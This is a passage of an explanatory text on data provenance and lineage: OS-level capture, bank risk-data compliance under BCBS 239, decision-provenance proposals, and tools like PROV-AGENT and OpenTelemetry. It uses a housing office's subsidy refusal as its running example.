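OpenLineage also has an optional format for column-level lineage. For each column of an output table, it lists the input columns that went into it and can mark each as direct or indirect. For example, a report's average income depends directly on the payslip amounts if the job computes the average from them, and indirectly on the tenants' district if the job uses that column to decide which tenants to include. Wang and Madnick made much the same distinction with their source tags in 1990.

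Column-level lineage is coarser than how-provenance. It shows that the average is calculated from payslip amounts, but not which payslips were included, so it could not reveal that one tenant's payslip was missing. Tools generally obtain column-level lineage by analyzing the query or the processing plan derived from it. This is harder when the pipeline includes a custom program, and a language model provides nothing comparable to analyze.

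### The operating system and the dependency explosion

The operating system can also capture provenance. Programs go through it whenever they open or save a file or send data over a network, so it can record these events without their cooperation. It would register the officer's use of a word processor, which the workflow engine missed. But it cannot follow what a program does with data in its own memory, which causes serious problems for long-running programs.

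Suppose the summarizing program starts in the morning and handles 200 tenants in turn, each time reading one file and writing one summary. When the program writes the second summary, it has already read two files, and the operating system cannot rule out that both affected it. By the last summary it has read 200. A cautious record therefore contains

1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100

possible dependencies, of which 200 are real. Researchers call this *dependency explosion*. The last tenant's upstream query would return 199 strangers' files, and a search forward from one faulty file in the morning would cast doubt on every later summary that day. The cause is the same as in the earlier example of an officer's working day recorded as one activity: the unit is too large.

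Lee, Zhang and Xu proposed a remedy in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013). They wanted to help investigators trace a cyberattack from a suspicious file back to whatever let the attacker in. They noticed that long-running programs tend to work in loops, with each pass handling one request. Their system, BEEP, finds these loops in the compiled program and logs a marker at the start and end of each pass. Each pass then counts as a separate unit, which would bring the dependencies in the housing example back down to 200.

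Dividing the work this way could also remove real dependencies, since one pass may leave data in memory that another reads. BEEP therefore looks for these dependencies and logs them too. An AI agent that kept notes on earlier tenants while it worked on later ones would be a difficult case, because its summaries could depend on other tenants' files and a record divided only by tenant would hide that.

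Capturing provenance can slow a system only slightly. Lee and colleagues found that BEEP slowed the programs they tested by less than 1.4 percent and increased the log's size by about 12 percent on average. In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, Bates, Tian and colleagues (2015) built capture into the core of the operating system and found that compiling Linux, a standard heavy task, took 2.7 percent longer. These figures come from different set-ups and measure different things, so they do not show which design has less overhead. A program that constantly opens and saves small files would also produce more activity to record than one that mostly calculates.

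Missier points out that a provenance record may become far larger than the data it describes if it includes intermediate results. One way to save space is to discard those results and recompute them when somebody asks, which is reasonable if the calculation always gives the same answer. A language model may word its summary differently the second time, so the housing office would have to keep the original text.

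Large records also need simplifying before most people can use them. A *view* over provenance can merge several steps into one, or hide details that a reader isn't allowed to see. Missier notes that this conflicts with making the record tamper-evident, because hiding part of a record changes it. In the housing office, the tenant might be entitled to the history of the refusal but not to other tenants' names, so the office would need a way to remove those names without making the record look altered.

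### Lineage in large banks

These techniques work where developers have installed them, and banking supervisors have spent more than a decade checking how well large organizations do this. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that banks' computer systems were inadequate for managing risk across the whole business. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published principles for collecting and reporting risk data, known as BCBS 239. To state how much it could lose if a certain borrower fails, a bank has to combine figures from many systems, and lineage lets it check where those figures came from.

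The expected date for compliance was 2016. That year the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks, began a review of 25 of them that included tracing the lineage of credit-risk data. According to the ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024), none of the 25 had fully followed the principles. The ECB saw large miscalculations of important risk ratios and attributed them to reconciliation errors, extensive manual adjustments, inconsistent or incomplete data and weak controls. In many cases a monthly risk report took 40 or more working days to produce, so its data were already about two months old.

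Worldwide results were only slightly better. In its April 2020 report, the Basel Committee had found no fully compliant bank. Its next assessment, *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), used data from June 2022 and covered 31 of the world's most systemically important banks. Two banks complied fully with every principle, and no principle had full compliance from all 31. Most ratings were "largely compliant" or better, but average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports had slipped since 2019. The Committee cautions that the decline may partly reflect more intrusive inspections, which find more faults.

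Several banks still lacked complete lineage and a common *taxonomy*, a shared set of definitions for their data. The two problems make each other worse. If two subsidiaries define "exposure" differently, their combined total has no clear meaning, even if every figure in it can be traced. Old systems, fragmented technology and manual processing were the other persistent obstacles. Supervisors found that banks' improvement programs often had too little funding and board attention.

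Some banks considered themselves fully compliant while still working through repair programs lasting several years. According to the supervisors, most of these banks interpreted the principles more narrowly than their data problems warranted. This is a reason to be cautious about any survey in which organizations rate their own records.

The level of detail was also a problem. One bank had mainly captured and reported totals for the whole group, and recent market stress made it realize that it needed its exposures to individual counterparties (the other parties to its contracts). A record designed to answer expected questions can thus be useless for an unexpected one that matters. Other banks have responded by collecting individual transactions instead of totals from their subsidiaries.

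In its 2024 guide, the ECB said it wants banks to have complete and up-to-date lineage for their main risk indicators and the critical data behind them. The lineage should start where the data first enters a system and reach the level of individual attributes, which often correspond to columns in a table. It should let a bank quickly trace an error to its source and check that its quality controls are in the right places. The ECB also wants banks to apply the same rules to end-user computing, meaning the spreadsheets and small applications that staff build for themselves. Lineage software can easily lose track of data in these tools.

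Progress has remained slow. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) report no improvement in the average score for risk data between 2024 and 2025. Inspections from 2022 to 2024 and further reviews in 2024 found weaknesses in governance, data infrastructure, and data accuracy and integrity. In January 2026, the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) still listed lineage among the difficult parts. The newsletter, which draws on meetings with supervisors and banks, gives no count of compliant banks but offers reasons for the difficulty. Data is spread over many systems, some of them old, and suitable commercial products are hard to find. Lineage also changes as the systems change, so a bank must keep maintaining its data map.

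According to the Association of German Banks' position paper *understanding, interpreting and opportunities in implementing the RDARR Guide* (May 2026), the ECB's demands on lineage and end-user computing led banks to reassess their data management and, depending on where they started, to develop it further. This is not an independent account, since the association represents the banks concerned, and a bank can reassess its data management without having a working trace.

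The compliance figures cover more than lineage, so a bank with excellent lineage can fail because its reports arrive late. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that ordinary offices will keep complete records, since these banks have large budgets and supervisors who can impose penalties. A housing office has far fewer systems to connect, which should help, but probably nobody inspects its lineage.

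### What the systems record about people

A single event looks very different at each level. These are the traces that the manager's forty-second approval might leave in a typical installation.

| Level | Trace of the approval | Who appears in it |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The letter's status changes from "draft" to "approved" | Often one account that the approval software uses for everybody |
| Workflow engine | An approval step finishes, with the letter as input and the refusal as output | The manager's login, if the engine controls the approval screen |
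| Pipeline events | A nightly job copies the refusal into a table of decisions | The team listed as the job's owner, if anyone has filled that in |
| Operating system | A server program reads and writes some files | The account under which the server runs |

Only the workflow engine is likely to identify the manager, and even then it records only a login. Missier observes that when people take part in a process, provenance capture is limited to what they do through a user interface. Developers have to build a separate solution for each case, and in 2016 Missier knew of no published case studies.

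Banks assign named owners to data. In one framework that the Basel Committee describes, every data item has an owner along its whole route through the bank, who can explain what a figure means and must fix any errors in it. This responsibility covers only the figure. Someone else may have relied on it to refuse a loan, and lineage software normally traces data only as far as the report.

The ECB's expectations for manual workarounds come closer to covering decisions. If staff override a value by hand, the bank should have controls, such as a check by a second person, and an audit trail of changes, overrides and sign-offs. For the housing office, the equivalent would be a record that the officer changed a sentence and the manager accepted the change. That record would not show whether the manager had compared the new sentence with the payslips.

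Studying more deployed systems of the same kind cannot establish whether their lineage records are complete or whether the recorded data influenced a decision. Deployed systems have no complete reference record to check against. If an analyst's spreadsheet never entered the lineage graph, the graph looks as complete as it would if the spreadsheet did not exist, and somebody has to discover the gap by other means, such as an inspection or a comparison with another system's figures. Some supervisors run "fire drills", in which a bank must assemble risk data for a simulated crisis. These drills test whether the bank can find and combine its data under pressure, but not whether a figure in last year's report changed anyone's mind, since nobody can rerun the meeting without that figure.

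## Proposals for recording decisions as well as data

Lineage software usually stops following data once it reaches a report or a letter. Researchers who want records to go further disagree about what else to include. One proposal traces data through the decision to its effects. Another covers the whole life of a decision system, starting before anyone buys it. Others call for a separate account of the act of deciding. The evidence for all these proposals is mainly arguments and invented examples.

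### Tracing data into and out of a decision

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose using provenance methods to expose what they call decision pipelines. A pipeline consists of the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and the effects that follow from it. It includes choices people make while designing a system as well as those the system makes in operation.

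Their main concern is chains of systems with different owners. In their example, a sensor feeds a predictive model, which writes its predictions to a database. Another program queries the database and passes the result to a second model, which triggers an action. A different organization may run each part, and most cannot follow the data beyond their own part. If the sensor is faulty, someone harmed by the final action may not know which organization to complain to. The housing office could easily be in this position if one company ran the summarizer, another ran the scoring tool, and the office controlled only the approval screen.

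Singh and colleagues expect six benefits from a trace that crosses these boundaries:

- Designers and operators would understand their systems better and could fix problems before they spread.
- Organizations could meet legal obligations more easily, for example by finding every copy of a person's data when that person asks for its erasure.
- Regulators could check whether data flows are appropriate, and organizations could check their suppliers.
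- Engineers could find out whether a bad outcome began with a faulty sensor, poorly chosen data or a misapplied model.
- Investigators could identify which organization's system caused harm, and operators could show that they had acted properly.
- Users could see where a service would send their data before deciding whether to use it.

Some of these benefits do not depend on anyone reading the record afterwards. For example, software could use provenance to withhold a person's data from a model unless that person had agreed to fully automated decisions.

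The benefit for legal liability needs the most qualification. Ujcich, Bates and Sanders, in *Data Provenance for Accountability Mechanisms and Properties*, show why a PROV graph does not settle who was responsible. Suppose one agent deliberately creates a corrupted item, a second agent uses it to produce another corrupted item, and a third uses the second item and breaks a rule. An auditor would suspect only the third agent after looking at the last step, but all three after following the whole graph.

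Ujcich and colleagues turn to a measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern:

ρ = 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of other events that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the event in question. If a correct summary alone would have got the tenant the subsidy, *n* is 0 and the faulty summary's responsibility is 1. Now suppose the scoring tool had taken its income figure from an old tax notice, and that either a bad summary or a bad score was enough for a refusal. Correcting the summary would then have changed the outcome only if the score was corrected too, so *n* is 1 and the summary's responsibility falls to 1/2.

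Both calculations require knowing what would have happened otherwise, which the record of a single run does not show. Ujcich and colleagues find this by comparing the failed run with a record of a correct one. Blame is even harder to determine, because it depends on what each agent knew or should have known, and because something outside the record may have caused the failure.

Singh and colleagues present a concept, not a working system, and acknowledge the obstacles to building one. Recording built into each application captures only what its developers anticipated, while recording in the operating system produces too much data. Neither method captures an employee's intentions, so somebody has to enter those by hand. The records would probably remain spread across organizations, which would need to agree on who may search them and how long to keep them. Trust is a problem because a record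 can expose its keeper to penalties. The organizations would also need a common vocabulary, for which PROV is a starting point, and ways to present the records to people who can't read a provenance graph.

### DecPROV and the options nobody chose

Singh and colleagues distinguish their concept, decision provenance, from the similarly named Decision Provenance ontology (DecPROV). DecPROV is an ontology, or formal vocabulary, for describing the steps within one decision, whereas decision provenance follows data between systems.

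PROV has no terms for reasons. *Modelling causes for actions with the Decision and PROV ontologies* (Car, 2017) addresses this by adapting the Decision Ontology, which a W3C incubator group published in 2012 as a possible basis for a standard that never followed.

In DecPROV, a *Question* starts two or more *Option Selections*, activities in which somebody considers an option. Each uses *Requirements*, the conditions the option must meet. One Option Selection generates the *Answer*, and the others generate nothing. In the housing case, the question would be what to do about the application, and the options might be to grant it, refuse it or ask for more papers. A reader could then see that somebody had considered asking for more papers, which PROV's basic terms cannot show.

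Car still finds unchosen options hard to record, because the number of things that did not happen is unlimited. The solution is to record the act of considering an option, which did happen. In one of Car's examples, Nick took out the rubbish. In the record, this action results from a choice between taking out the rubbish and doing some modelling, and only the first option led to a plan.

A detailed DecPROV record needs at least two Option Selections for every question, so if the manager never considered an alternative during the forty seconds, someone would have to invent one. Car also allows a short form with only the question, the decision-making and the answer, which would be truthful here but would explain nothing. *Decision Provenance ontology (DecPROV)*, Car's documentation for the vocabulary, restricts its use to decisions already made, so an office could not use it to set out beforehand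 which options a manager ought to consider.

### Records from the whole life of a system

A trace that begins with the tenant's file can't show why the office bought a summarizer or whether anybody tested it. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose keeping records from every stage of a system's life, so that people can review both individual decisions and the process that produced them. They call this reviewability.

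The idea comes from English administrative law, where courts generally examine how a public body reached its decision, not whether the decision was right. The law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but decision makers must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. They may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can check compliance with such rules without understanding how a model works, as long as the reviewer knows which factors its designers selected, what data went into it, and which of its outputs a person relied on.

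Their framework has four stages. The last column applies it to the housing office.

| Stage | Steps | Records the office might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why it wanted automatic summaries, which risks it foresaw, and what the contract lets it inspect |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Whether the supplier tested the model on files in which a tenant's income changes |
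| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | How it trained managers, what the approval screen displayed, and what followed from the refusal |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Any check of past refusals, and what it told the tenant |

Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian case that suggests procurement can affect a tenant's complaint. An applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it. The agency needed a contractual right to that information; more detailed logging of individual decisions would not have removed the obstacle.

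Developers should also record the choices they make in testing. Critics said that a model that predicts reoffending in the United States was racially biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers answered that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whether they were black or white. Each side relied on a reasonable definition of fairness, but no model could satisfy both definitions in practice. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that a developer should record which definition it chose, so that others can dispute the choice.

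One proposal sets four tests for deciding what to keep. Information should be relevant to the people who may demand an account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate to the level of detail they need, and comprehensible to them. A log of every call to the summarizer might pass all four tests for an engineer but be incomprehensible to a tenant.

Keeping everything is a poor strategy because it takes up storage, endangers the privacy of people in the files, and gives reviewers too much to search. Keeping too little can also mislead. If the housing office had detailed records of its scoring tool but none of its summarizer, an investigator might well blame the score.

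Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential to record what happens when people use a system, because daily practice often departs from written procedure. The office's manual may tell managers to open the file before approving a refusal, but only a record of the manager's actions could show that this manager had not opened it.

Cobbe and colleagues' framework does not prescribe formats, and they accept that even a reviewable system may reveal little about the business interests behind it. The four tests also depend heavily on whom the office expects to answer to. An office that expects questions from auditors but not from tenants could apply the tests in good faith and keep almost no records that would help a tenant.

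### Notations for issues, choices and rules

The issue-based information system, from a 1970 paper by Kunz and Rittel, is the oldest of the planners' and designers' notations that Brandes considers. It represents the issues in a debate, the positions people take on each issue, and the arguments for and against each position. In the housing case, one position would be to refuse the subsidy. The older payslips would support an argument for refusing, and the recent ones an argument against. Design space analysis, which MacLean and colleagues introduced in 1991 for designing user interfaces, records questions, options and the criteria for choosing between them.

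Software teams use a simpler format, the architecture decision record, which Nygard described in 2011. Each record briefly gives the context of a significant decision, the decision itself, its consequences and its status, such as "proposed" or "accepted". If the team later changes the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. This format would suit the office's choice to introduce a summarizer better than the hundreds of refusals that follow. Brandes's objection about the missing authority or rule applies to all these formats.

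Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the Object Management Group, does represent rules. Car describes it as mature and very widely used in business process modelling, so it is an exception to the general lack of evidence about adoption. A simplified decision table in this style might look like this:

| Income in the papers | Do the papers agree? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | Yes | Refuse |
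| At or below the limit | Yes | Grant |
| Any | No | Ask for more papers |

Exactly one row applies to each case here, though DMN also allows tables in which several rows apply at once. Under this rule, the tenant should have received a request for more papers. But if the software took its values from the summary, which did not mention the fall in income, it would find that the papers agreed and select the first row, applying the correct rule to the wrong facts.

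An organization also needs a record of how somebody applied a rule in a given case. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes one format, Solozobov's Decision Event Schema. Its six groups of properties cover the decision's context, its logic, its boundary with other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and its timing. The override group is meant to provide evidence of independent human judgment. In the housing case, that group would presumably show no override, whether or not the manager had read the letter.

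### Brandes's ten questions

Brandes sets out the most detailed requirements for a record of one decision. The record must be true, and it must let a reader who has only the record and the items it cites do four things with the decision:

- *Explain* it, by understanding why it came out as it did.
- *Bound* it, by knowing what they may and may not rely on it for.
- *Re-derive* it, by repeating the steps or seeing exactly why that is impossible.
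- *Challenge* it, by knowing what they can dispute and where.

Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, and includes a question only if a record that answered just the other nine would fail at least one use. The answers below are for a truthful record of the refused subsidy, written by someone who knew about the omission.

| Question | Uses | Answer in the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| What did somebody assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The draft letter asserted that the tenant did not qualify |
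| Why was the matter unsettled? | Explain, bound | Older and recent papers gave different incomes |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The letter and the edited summary, without the file |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The manager, for the housing office |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | This year's income limit, applied to the income in the summary |
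| What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | A refusal of this application |
| What does the status not establish? | Bound | That the tenant's present income is above the limit |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge | The income figure behind it must be current |
| Can anyone repeat the decision, and which parts not? | Re-derive | The scoring, but not the manager's judgment |
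| On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Challenge | On new or overlooked evidence, before a different manager |

The tenant would have little trouble overturning the refusal with these answers, but nobody in the office knew enough to write them. Brandes requires a decision record only when there was something to settle, and a manager who had read only the summary would have thought the income was plainly above the limit. The office would have thought an ordinary log entry was enough because of the same omission that made the refusal wrong.

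Brandes separates four properties that a decision record may have. *Conformance* covers what a general-purpose program can check from the record, such as whether the required fields are present, filled in and consistent. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. For example, "Contact the responsible team" fills the field for challenges but doesn't help the tenant much. *Fidelity*, as before, means that the record describes the decision accurately. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes may be wrong. Brandes allows this deliberately, because an accurate and specific record of a bad refusal lets somebody find the mistake.

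Brandes had earlier written the Disposition Record Kernel, a record format defined as a JSON Schema (a machine-readable description of the fields a file must contain). To test how much a program can check, Brandes wrote three synthetic records in this format, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image for an advertising campaign, and a change in a clinical trial registry, then made 164 variants, each with a single defect, and validated them against the schema.

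| Defect | Variants | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| A required top-level property is missing | 51 | 51 |
| A field that answers one of the ten questions is empty | 60 | 0 |
| A field required for that type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record conflict, for example because the rule cites evidence that the record does not list | 30 | 0 |

Brandes chose the number of variants in each group and designed the last three groups so that the schema would accept them, so the result is not a detection rate for real records. Three additional checks caught all the remaining defects, but Brandes had written them for that purpose.

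The schema accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the reasons, the scope, the limits and the route for a challenge were all blank. The additional checks rejected that record but accepted all five template-generated example records that came with the format. The records for a dispute over a label and a decision to admit a piece of software gave the same generic route for a challenge.

Brandes also constructed two flawed records that pass every check. In one, an annotator and a model had disagreed with the chosen label, and Brandes rewrote their disagreement as agreement. Nothing within the record reveals the change. The other accurately records a mistake, in which a rule about changes made after a clinical trial began was applied to a change made before it began. A reader can find this mistake by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence and getting a different result. A good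 record would help the tenant in the same way if the manager had misread the income limit, but not if the office had falsified the list of papers it considered.

Even this recent format has no evidence type for an AI model's output, so Brandes had to record the model's label as a "system event". More importantly, nobody has tested whether readers can use such a record better than a conventional one, and no organization has tried the format on its own decisions. Brandes did apply the questions to published statements of reasons from online platforms, and the statements left several questions almost entirely unanswered.

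### Arguments linked to evidence

A weak argument can be hard to notice in a paragraph of fluent text, even when that paragraph is one field in a structured form. An argument graph splits the reasoning into separate claims and links each one to its support. Engineers use similar structures to argue that a railway or an aircraft system is safe.

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes that a language model draft such a graph and that a conventional program decide whether to admit it to the official record. The graph has separate nodes for claims, rules, evidence and assumptions, among others. The program applies five tests:

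- Every claim has at least one link to evidence, or a label that marks it as an assumption for a person to approve.
- All the evidence comes from permitted sources.
- The graph includes every step that the rules require.
- No claims directly contradict each other without an explicit note of the conflict.
- Every part that a model wrote has PROV links to the model's version, the version of its instructions, the documents it retrieved and any human edits.

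If a graph fails, the program reports the reason, and the model or a person tries again. Unlike the other proposals for recording a decision's reasons, this one could stop a refusal before it reached the tenant. Moghaddam describes the design and gives some examples of how it should behave, but reports no trial.

Moghaddam argues that unsupported claims cannot enter the record. This is too strong if "unsupported" has its ordinary meaning. The program checks that a link to evidence exists, but the linked document may not support the claim. In the housing case, the claim "income is above the limit" could link to an old payslip, which is genuine and comes from a permitted source. If the model left the recent payslips out of the graph, the program would have no contradiction to detect. Requiring a step that compares the three most recent payslips would help with this kind of mistake, but the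 office would have to anticipate it.

In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, Akhtar and Freeman (2026) use argument graphs to record disagreement between AI agents and a human reviewer. Several agents submit arguments for and against each possible answer. The reviewer can accept, reject, change or add arguments, and the system keeps the originals and the reviewer's reasons.

A program scores the arguments. Each starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and the program repeatedly updates its strength:

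new strength = σ(base score + 0.3 × supporters' strengths − 0.3 × attackers' strengths)

The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Akhtar and Freeman's synthetic example concerns a ventilation unit with either a faulty sensor or a loose linkage on a damper, the flap that controls the airflow. One argument for the sensor is a fault code, with a base score of 0.70. Its two supporters have scores of 0.65 and 0.80, and its two attackers have 0.75 each. The first update gives

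σ(0.70 + 0.3 × 1.45 − 0.3 × 1.50) = σ(0.685) ≈ 0.665

After ten updates, the program adds up the strengths of the arguments for each explanation and subtracts those against it. The sensor leads 0.907 to 0.839. The reviewer then rejects an argument based on a service bulletin, because the bulletin covers units with different serial numbers, and adds the argument that replacing the sensor did not fix the fault. The sensor's total drops to −1.016, and the linkage becomes the leading explanation.

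The rejected argument and the reason for rejecting it are more valuable in this record than the scores. Akhtar and Freeman chose the base scores by hand to illustrate the method. Two of the arguments for the sensor come from the same warranty claim, so the program may be counting one piece of evidence twice. In their other example, the screen shows totals of 0.045 and 0.044 as 1.00 and 0.99, which a reviewer could mistake for high confidence. Their published software also overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time, so it does not yet keep the full history they call for. They have not measured the effect on the quality of decisions. Akhtar works for the company that makes the database the software uses.

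This design could have helped the tenant, because an agent that read the payslips separately might have shown the manager the fall in income as an argument against refusal. But a manager in a hurry could still have accepted every argument without reading it, and the record would then list accepted arguments instead of a single approval.

### What each record would have caught

The table compares the proposals on some possible faults in the housing case. It assumes that the office carried out each one competently.

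| Fault | Trace of data flow | Records of the whole process | Record of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary omitted the fall in income | Only if the trace shows which papers the model drew on | Perhaps, if tests included files with changing incomes | Only if someone compared the summary with the file |
| The manager did not open the file | Yes, if the software logs every opening of a file | Yes, if the office records what managers actually do | Only if the manager admits it |
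| The office applied last year's income limit | Shows which versions the software retrieved | Shows which version the office had installed | Yes, if it names the rule truthfully |
| The same fault affected other tenants | Yes, by searching forward from the summarizer | Yes, if the office reviews past refusals | No, because it covers one case |
| The tenant does not know how to object | Shows which organizations took part | Perhaps, through the disclosure process | Yes |

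No proposal reliably catches the omission, which is the fault that matters most to this tenant. The office's best chance of catching it would have been to test the summarizer on similar files before the refusal. The trace of data flow is the most dependable evidence that the manager didn't open the file, because it doesn't rely on the manager's own account, but the office would still have to rule out that the manager had read a paper copy.

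An office could combine these proposals. Cobbe and colleagues suggest decision provenance as a way to fill gaps in their own framework, and Brandes treats provenance as evidence that a decision record can cite. But the work falls on different people. Software can collect much of a data trace automatically, and the office writes most commissioning documents once, while a decision record takes someone's time in every case. A manager who spends forty seconds on an approval is unlikely to spend ten minutes answering ten questions about it, and would probably use a template or ask a language model to fill in the answers.

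## Prototypes that record AI output and human edits

Few managers will write a detailed record of each approval, so software has to collect what it can while people work. Researchers have built several programs that do this. Most record either what a language model receives and returns or what people do with the result. One project turns such records into sentences for the person affected by a decision.

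### A model call in PROV-AGENT

In the PROV listing for the housing case, a single statement connects the model's summary to the tenant's file. The statement doesn't show what instructions the model received or whether its input included the recent payslips. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover this step.

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks. It acts by running functions called tools, such as a database search. PROV-AGENT takes much of its vocabulary from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

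| Class | PROV type | What it represents | Main links |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | Agent | The program that acts | Has an association with each tool execution |
| `AgentTool` | Activity | One execution of a tool | Uses and generates data, and has a `wasInformedBy` link to each model call |
| `AIModelInvocation` | Activity | One call to a model | Uses a prompt and a model, and generates a response |
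| `Prompt` | Entity | What the program sends to the model | Input to the call |
| `AIModel` | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings | Input to the call |
| `ResponseData` | Entity | What the model returns | Output of the call, with an attribution to the agent |

Ordinary steps that involve no AI are also activities, and the data they use and generate are entities, so everything fits into one graph. These statements describe the summary in the housing case:

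```
wasAssociatedWith(summarize, assistant, -)   // tool execution, AI agent
used(summarize, file, -)
wasInformedBy(summarize, call)               // model invocation
used(call, prompt, -)
used(call, model, -)
wasGeneratedBy(response, call, -)
wasAttributedTo(response, assistant)
wasGeneratedBy(summary1, summarize, -)
wasAttributedTo(summary1, assistant)
```

In the earlier listing, the model was an agent. Here the agent is the program that calls the model, and the model is an entity with a name and settings. This division is sensible because an office could replace the model and keep the program.

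The prompt is the most useful addition for the tenant. If it contains the recent payslips, the model received them and left out the fall in income. If it doesn't, the program that assembled the prompt is at fault, and a better model would not have helped.

The link between the tool and the model call is less precise. If the tool calls the model three times and discards two of the responses, the graph connects the tool to all three calls in the same way.

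### From the call to the database

Souza and colleagues built PROV-AGENT into Flowcept, open-source software that collects provenance from programs running in different places. A call passes through it as follows:

1. When the server that provides the tools starts, it registers the agent with a name and an identifier.
2. A developer has put the line `@flowcept_agent_tool` above the tool's code. Each time the tool runs, Flowcept therefore records its inputs and outputs.
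3. The tool sends its prompt through a piece of software called `FlowceptLLM`, which passes it to the model and keeps the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings.
4. Flowcept links the tool execution to the model call.
5. A central service converts the incoming messages to a common format based on PROV and stores them in a database.

*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) includes an example message from a chemistry calculation. The message identifies the task, workflow and computer, lists the values used and generated, and gives start and end times about 57 milliseconds apart. Flowcept holds messages in memory and sends them in batches to reduce interference with the main program. A crash could presumably lose any messages still in memory.

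The database stores the graph in a simpler form, with just two types of record, one for workflows and one for tasks, according to Flowcept's *Data Schemas*. Agents appear as fields in these records, and shared identifiers preserve the graph's links. The first implementation of PROV-AGENT stores only the agent's name and identifier, although the model can also hold the versions of the agent's tools. A developer also has to add the recording line to every tool, so an office could easily leave one unrecorded.

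Users can ask the database questions in ordinary language. A language model translates each question into a database query, using a description of the fields instead of the full records. This helps auditors who can't write queries, but they should also check the query, because a mistranslated query can return a plausible answer to a different question.

### Printing metal, layer by layer

Souza and colleagues tested PROV-AGENT on a workflow that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing for a metal 3D printer. Sensors collect data as the printer builds each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer simulates possible choices for the next layer, and another program scores them. An AI agent then sends the scores, earlier decisions and user guidance to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which selects an option. Each decision becomes part of the input to the next, so one error could affect the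 rest of the object.

The evaluation consists of five example queries.

| Question | What the query follows |
|---|---|
| What led to this decision? | Back through the tool execution, scores, simulation and previous decision to the sensor data and the experiment's setup |
| Which options did the agent have for layer 2, and why did it choose this one? | Back to the scores, the simulation results and the model's response |
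| What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision? | Back to the model call |
| How did a decision influence later steps? | Forward through the decisions for all later layers |
| Where did an error begin, and where did it spread? | Back to find the source, then forward to find affected results |

Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, and they ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one. Souza and colleagues show that the graph contains the paths each query needs, but they don't report how many errors the queries helped anyone find or whether ordinary logs would have worked as well.

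The query about influence, like the forward search in the housing case, finds everything that could have been affected. For layer 2 of an object with 1,000 layers, it would return all 998 later decisions. The query about a surprising decision can be run only after somebody notices that the decision is surprising. It takes the agent's reasons from the text of the model's response, which may not accurately describe how the model reached its choice.

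Printing is easier to record than an office decision because software generates and scores the rejected options, which enter the record without extra work. PROV-AGENT can associate a person with a whole campaign of work, but it has no class for editing or approving an agent's output.

### Model telemetry

Many companies already collect telemetry, data for monitoring how their software runs. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardizes this data. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the fields for a call to a model.

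The conventions require recording the type of operation and the provider. They recommend recording the model's settings, the model that responded, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the input and output. A separate field holds the name of the model that the program requested, so an office could notice if the provider used a different one.

Recording instructions, inputs and outputs is optional, and the software should not do it by default because they are often large and may contain personal information. A default span for the tenant's summary might show that a certain model received 3,000 tokens and returned 150. This would help the office check its bill, but it wouldn't show whether the payslips were in the prompt.

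An office can choose to record the text. For production systems that handle sensitive data or a large volume of it, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage and putting a reference in the span. The office can then let engineers see response times without letting them read tenants' payslips.

Telemetry also differs from provenance in that systems may keep only a sample of spans. A sample is usually enough to estimate how often calls fail, but an office that kept one call in a hundred would have no record of the summary for most tenants.

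The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026 and still had no official release on 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the software company TrueFoundry's website.

### People who change a running process

Scientists needed records of human intervention before AI agents became common. Large simulations can run for weeks, and users often adjust them along the way. *Provenance of Dynamic Adaptations in User-steered Dataflows* (Souza and Mattoso, 2018) describes a simulation of turbidity currents, which are underwater flows of sediment. Its main calculation had more than 70 parameters. The user made changes several times during a run and lost track of them.

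PROV-DfA, an extension of PROV, represents each change as an activity linked to the person who made it. The record includes the time and can include a note on what was happening. In one example, a user changes a tolerance from 0.00001 to 0.001. The new value becomes a new entity with a revision link to the old one, and the record identifies the calculations running at the time. The user can then compare the results from ten iterations before the change with those from ten iterations after it.

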